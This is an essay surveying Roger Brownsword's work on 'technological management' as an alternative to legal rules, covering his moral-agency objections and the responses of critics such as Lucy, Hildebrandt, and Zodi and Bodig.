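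This leaves people free to disobey but distorts their motive for obeying. A person who is certain to be caught has an overwhelming selfish reason to obey, so she will usually do the right thing, but seldom for the right reason. One objection is that many people on the East coast already obey out of fear, and better detection only adds to it. Brownsword answers with Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Moral reasons matter most when nobody will find out, and a low risk of punishment leaves some room for them. That is a good answer for people who are still learning to care about others, but it is less convincing for someone who would never steal anyway, since she can keep her moral reasons when the shop installs a camera.

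The proposal also gives Alex the same choice between obeying and being punished, whether the offence is vandalism or murder. To show the problem, Brownsword imagines that reformers succeed with Alex, only for another young thug to choose him as a first victim. East coast regulators also don't learn from experience under this proposal. They have to keep offering the choice to a man who has refused to obey many times, even though they don't regard punishment as a fee for permitted conduct, like the charge for pay-per-view television. At some point it seems sensible to take the choice away from him.

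### Preventing the worst crimes

The prevention proposal allows technology at all three points, with a limit at each. Regulators may design out only the conduct that most seriously threatens people's basic interests, so Alex could still make a nuisance of himself but could not maim anyone. If the community sees no room for debate about whether such conduct is wrong, regulators may design it out permanently, even by altering people's biology. Monitoring must not be unduly intrusive, which gives petty offenders some chance of escaping. Offenders must give informed consent to any treatment like Ludovico's.

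Critics could object that the line between dangerous and less dangerous acts is blurred, or that the consent of repeat offenders may count for little. Brownsword considers these objections minor compared with the loss of moral choice in the cases where the reasons for respecting others are strongest.

If that objection is right, regulators might do better to reverse the proposal. They could design out the annoying behaviour that British courts were then trying to control with Anti-Social Behaviour Orders, and leave serious crime possible, as the setting in which people learn to do right. Brownsword says this deserves further consideration but doubts the East coast would find it sensible. It is hard to imagine a government making graffiti impossible while leaving murder to people's consciences. But the idea follows quite directly from the objection, so anyone who finds the idea absurd has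 a reason to doubt the objection.

### Protecting the victim instead

By this point Brownsword had reached a stalemate. People on the East coast want the safety that the prevention proposal offers, but they also want everyone to learn why other people's basic interests deserve respect. He tried to break the stalemate by asking whether it matters whom the technology acts on. Regulators could protect Alex's targets instead of taking away his means of attack. Brownsword imagines a light, non-removable flak jacket, made possible by nanotechnology, that makes anyone who attacks the wearer feel as if he has hit a brick wall. Alex can still choose between right and wrong, however serious the wrong, but if he chooses wrong he hurts nobody except perhaps himself.

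The objection is that an attack that cannot hurt anyone is hardly wrong in the same sense as one that can, and that people will not learn to do right for the right reason unless they can do real harm.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The criminal law punishes attempts, and a man who shoots at someone without knowing that she is wearing a bulletproof vest has plainly done wrong. The objection is stronger if everyone knows about the jackets, because nobody can seriously try to do what he knows is impossible. Even then, it requires potential victims to go unprotected for the sake of their attackers' moral education, and few people would accept that as a reason to ban ordinary bulletproof vests.

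Brownsword thought the shield also deserved further consideration, but he found no obvious middle model and returned to comparing the two coasts. He still suspected that societies might be heading for some mixture of the two.

### Technological management

Brownsword's later work replaced the imagined coasts with a more practical term, "technological management", which appears in the subtitle of his 2011 *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* article, *Lost in Translation*. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) explains that technological management typically deals with risks by excluding certain actions, or the people who might otherwise break a rule or suffer when someone else breaks it. The term covers the design of products, places and, in future, people, and adds the automation of processes.

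Brownsword describes the move from rules to technological management as a shift from "ought" to "can". Under technological management, people find out what they can and cannot do, but may never learn what anyone thought they ought to do.

A shop that installs cameras and an alarm at the exit is only helping to enforce the rule against theft. It moves to technological management when nobody can leave with goods they have not paid for. The 2006 detection proposal is therefore not technological management, however good the detection. Brownsword quotes a similar scale for speeding from the criminologist Pat O'Malley. At the soft end, a device warns the driver. A more aggressive version reports the excess speed, and the distance driven at it, to a central registry. At the other end, the system disables the car or controls its brakes or accelerator remotely, which O'Malley calls a leap "from perfect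 detection to perfect prevention".

The early papers were mainly about crime, and their typical regulatee was Alex. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword 2015) added health and safety and environmental protection to the reasons for using technological management. A factory that runs entirely on robots has no workers to injure. The chaplain's objection to Alex's treatment applies less here, because the workers have not lost a chance to resist temptation, but their employer no longer has to decide whether to spend money on their safety.

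Brownsword also stopped limiting the term "regulator" to government. The 2019 article includes companies that protect their intellectual property and supermarkets that protect their trolleys. His account therefore covers the commercial power that had worried Lessig, which his earlier definition left out.

In the University of Bristol's lecture notice *In the Year 2061*, Brownsword predicted that the domain of law would shrink by that year as technological management replaced rules. The year 2061 will be the centenary of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*, the classic modern account of law as a system of rules. The abstract of the 2015 article seems milder, because it describes technological management as existing alongside legal, moral and social norms.

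It is not obvious how the rule of law can restrain regulators who stop using rules. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether the spirit of Lon Fuller's principles of legality could still apply. Fuller, an American legal philosopher, had argued that laws should, among other things, be public, stable and possible to obey. By 2019 Brownsword firmly believed that the ideal should apply to technological management too, so that anyone who uses it needs proper authority and has to stay within limits. This would protect citizens from arbitrary power, but it would not give them back the choice whether to comply.

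Brownsword's book *Law 3.0* sorts legal thinking into three kinds. As Lucy explains in his review, the book starts with the drones that closed Gatwick Airport in 2018. Law 1.0 involves applying general principles and trying to keep them coherent. Law 2.0 involves asking whether the rules achieve their purpose, as the government did when it widened the no-fly zone around airports. Law 3.0 also involves considering a technical solution, such as software that prevents a drone from flying near an airfield.

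### Three ranks of responsibility

Brownsword (2019), in *Law, Technology and Society*, and in the article of the same year, gave regulators three responsibilities. Brownsword ranks them in the article as follows:

1. **The commons.** Regulators must protect the conditions that any human community needs. These include the conditions for staying alive, for choosing and pursuing one's own purposes, and for developing and practising moral agency.
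2. **The community's fundamental values.** Regulators must respect the values that give their own community its identity, such as its particular understanding of human dignity.
3. **The balance of interests.** Regulators must look for an acceptable compromise between legitimate interests, for example between encouraging innovation and protecting the people it might harm.

A higher responsibility always outranks a lower one. The first applies everywhere, while the other two depend on what each community values.

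The early papers' concern survives in the first rank. Brownsword connects the conditions for moral agency with dignity, which he still understands as he did in 2006. He borrows an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an ancient Athens where the laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good. Brownsword concludes that the laws have compromised the citizens' moral agency by doing too much for them.

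The choice between East and West coast has moved to the second rank. Each community can decide how much it wants to rely on rules and on human officials. Some business communities might reject self-enforcing contracts because guaranteed performance leaves less room for trust. Others might prefer rules because they want to help make them and apply them flexibly. But if the first rank protects moral agency everywhere, no community may choose the pure West coast of 2005, and communities can choose only between mixtures of the two.

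This gives Brownsword part of an answer to the stalemate of 2006. A regulator may not sacrifice the conditions for moral agency to make enforcement cheaper or life more convenient, because those aims rank lower. However, protection from assault also belongs in the first rank, so the ranking cannot settle a conflict between the safety of Alex's victims and the development of Alex's conscience. It may help that the first rank protects the conditions for moral agency, not every occasion for using it. A community could then make murder impossible as long as people still had enough other serious choices to learn from. That would favour the prevention proposal, but somebody would still have to work out how many choices are enough.

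### Whether code will supersede law

Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law*, accepts Brownsword's account of where regulation is heading and makes a bolder prediction. He thinks that technological management has already become the default, and that a defining feature of modern law, which he calls "law's abstract judgment", will disappear well before 2061. Modern law usually treats people as if they were identical, judges them by the same general standards and accepts few excuses. In feudal England, by contrast, a person's rights and duties depended on whether he was, say, a baron or a serf. When an English court today decides whether a driver was negligent, it asks whether he drove as well as a reasonably competent driver, even if he was getting divorced, had flu and had slept badly. A car that cannot speed makes this kind of judgment unnecessary, because there is no speeding driver to judge.

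Lucy gives two main reasons for his prediction. The first is that technological management is hard to resist, because its benefits are so obvious and its drawbacks apparently so small. The second is that lawyers, insurers and politicians have treated litigation as a kind of disease for at least fifty years. In American federal courts, the share of civil cases that ended in a trial fell from 15.2 per cent in 1940 to 1.8 per cent in 2002. Technology could leave people little to litigate about by making it impossible to breach a contract or drive carelessly.

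The figures are striking, but they provide little evidence about technology. Lucy mentions other causes, including new court procedures, changes in law firms and judges who encourage settlement. The figures show that trials can disappear from a legal system without the system replacing its rules. In his review of Brownsword's books, Lucy also imagines other futures, including one in which some countries reject technological management and return to simple, general laws.

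Lucy's deeper worry is that human agency may wither. He compares agency to playing the piano, which people can do well only if they practise and make mistakes. His worry resembles Kerr's prediction about virtue and needs the same kind of evidence.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt disagrees with Brownsword about how to describe control by design. In a 2008 article that Brownsword quotes, she imagines a house with a smart energy meter. In one version, displays show how much energy the occupants are using, and the occupants decide what to do. In another, the house switches off the lights in empty rooms and, once consumption reaches a threshold, blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day. She calls the displays "regulative" and the automatic block "constitutive". Brownsword uses her distinction to separate technical assistance from full technological management.

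But Hildebrandt also treats such control as a kind of normativity, which Brownsword denies. Ződi and Bódig (2025) explain in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that her "technological normativity" covers the ways in which devices invite, enforce, inhibit or rule out behaviour, even if nobody intended the effect. Brownsword thinks that once design has removed a choice, only possibility and impossibility remain. They disagree partly about what the word "normativity" should cover. Hildebrandt's usage draws attention to the power of technology over people's lives, including power that nobody planned. Brownsword's is more useful for questions about moral choice, because it marks the point where a person's own reasons stop making a difference.

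Ződi and Bódig agree with Brownsword that a norm can guide people only if they have a practicable option of not complying. But they object to calling the technology entirely non-normative, and they use one of his examples, the golf cart, to explain why. A rule that penalises players for leaving the path guides the players. If satellite positioning keeps the carts on the path, the players no longer have a rule to follow, but the few people who control the carts' settings do.

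Partly for this reason, Ződi and Bódig call the death of law "premature at best". Control by code still depends on owners, designers and officials, and ordinary law governs all of them. They also argue that the law had begun to move in this direction long before computers. For example, a duty to install a fire alarm of a certain specification leaves people much less to decide than a duty not to injure others through carelessness. States have issued a growing number of detailed rules like the fire alarm duty, and these are comparatively easy to turn into software.

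Ződi and Bódig also doubt the contrast between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0, since lawyers can treat the same rules both as a coherent set of principles and as means to an end. Lucy supports this with a historical example from 1751, when four parliamentary committees were already trying to bring order to a mass of statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor.

Lucy could reply to the golf cart example that machine-learning systems might take over the design of controls, leaving fewer human designers for the law to guide. Ződi and Bódig call this hypothetical, and say that the basic picture changes only when nobody is responsible for what the technology does to people. That seems a sensible test, since a company can be answerable for a system even if none of its staff chose every setting.

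They are less confident that governments will keep control. Large internet platforms normally control users through code, and European law often leaves the platforms to work out the details. The EU's Digital Markets Act applied in practice to 22 services from six companies, and regulators who deal continually with so few powerful firms may compromise their own authority.

Ződi and Bódig make a strong case that code will not simply replace law. But they do not remove Brownsword's moral objection, and they accept that the technology no longer engages the reasoning of the people it restricts. The golfer has still lost her choice, even if the person who sets the carts has a rule to follow. A society in which a few designers follow rules and technology restricts everyone else would still have plenty of law, but it would closely resemble the West coast.

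### Brownsword's position in 2025

In *Five conversations*, which grew out of a lecture at Leiden in June 2024, Brownsword does not defend rules by claiming they work well. He says that lawyers exploit vague wording, selfish people choose to disobey, and the law mostly reacts after the damage is done. In *Technology As Regulation*, he expects discontent with rules to lead to support for technological tools. He also expects resistance where the tools violate dignity or privacy, are not trusted, or are not "human-centric".

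Brownsword separates two debates. One is about automation, or how far a community should remove human beings from the work of governing. The other is about technological management, which removes the option of disobeying. The difference matters for AI. If an automated system orders a woman to repay a benefit, she can still refuse, though she may have no human official to argue with. But if the technology stops her car from starting, she cannot disobey by driving it.

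Brownsword points to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by machines. He thinks this "red line" might hold for some time where people have had bad experiences with automated government, as in the Netherlands and Australia. He describes the EU's AI Act as, in effect, a complex set of terms for the socially acceptable use of AI, and expects disputes about what "human-centric" means under it. A community might also draw a red line against too much technological management, which he thinks may be much harder to introduce offline than online.

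The idea of a first rank is still central. Brownsword now describes its "foundational conditions" as respect for the planet's limits, peaceful coexistence and a setting that supports human agency. They bind everyone, whether or not a community recognises them. He applies the point to an April 2024 case in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached Article 8 of the human rights convention by failing to deal adequately with climate change. Brownsword would have preferred the court to say that Article 8 depends on a more basic right to protection from such harm. He thinks the Council of Europe's new convention on AI missed a similar opportunity to clarify what good governance requires.

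Brownsword does not expect anyone to settle the conflict between rules and technology permanently. In 2006 he looked for a principled stopping point between the two. His "best guess" in 2025 is that communities will keep reviewing and renegotiating their red lines.
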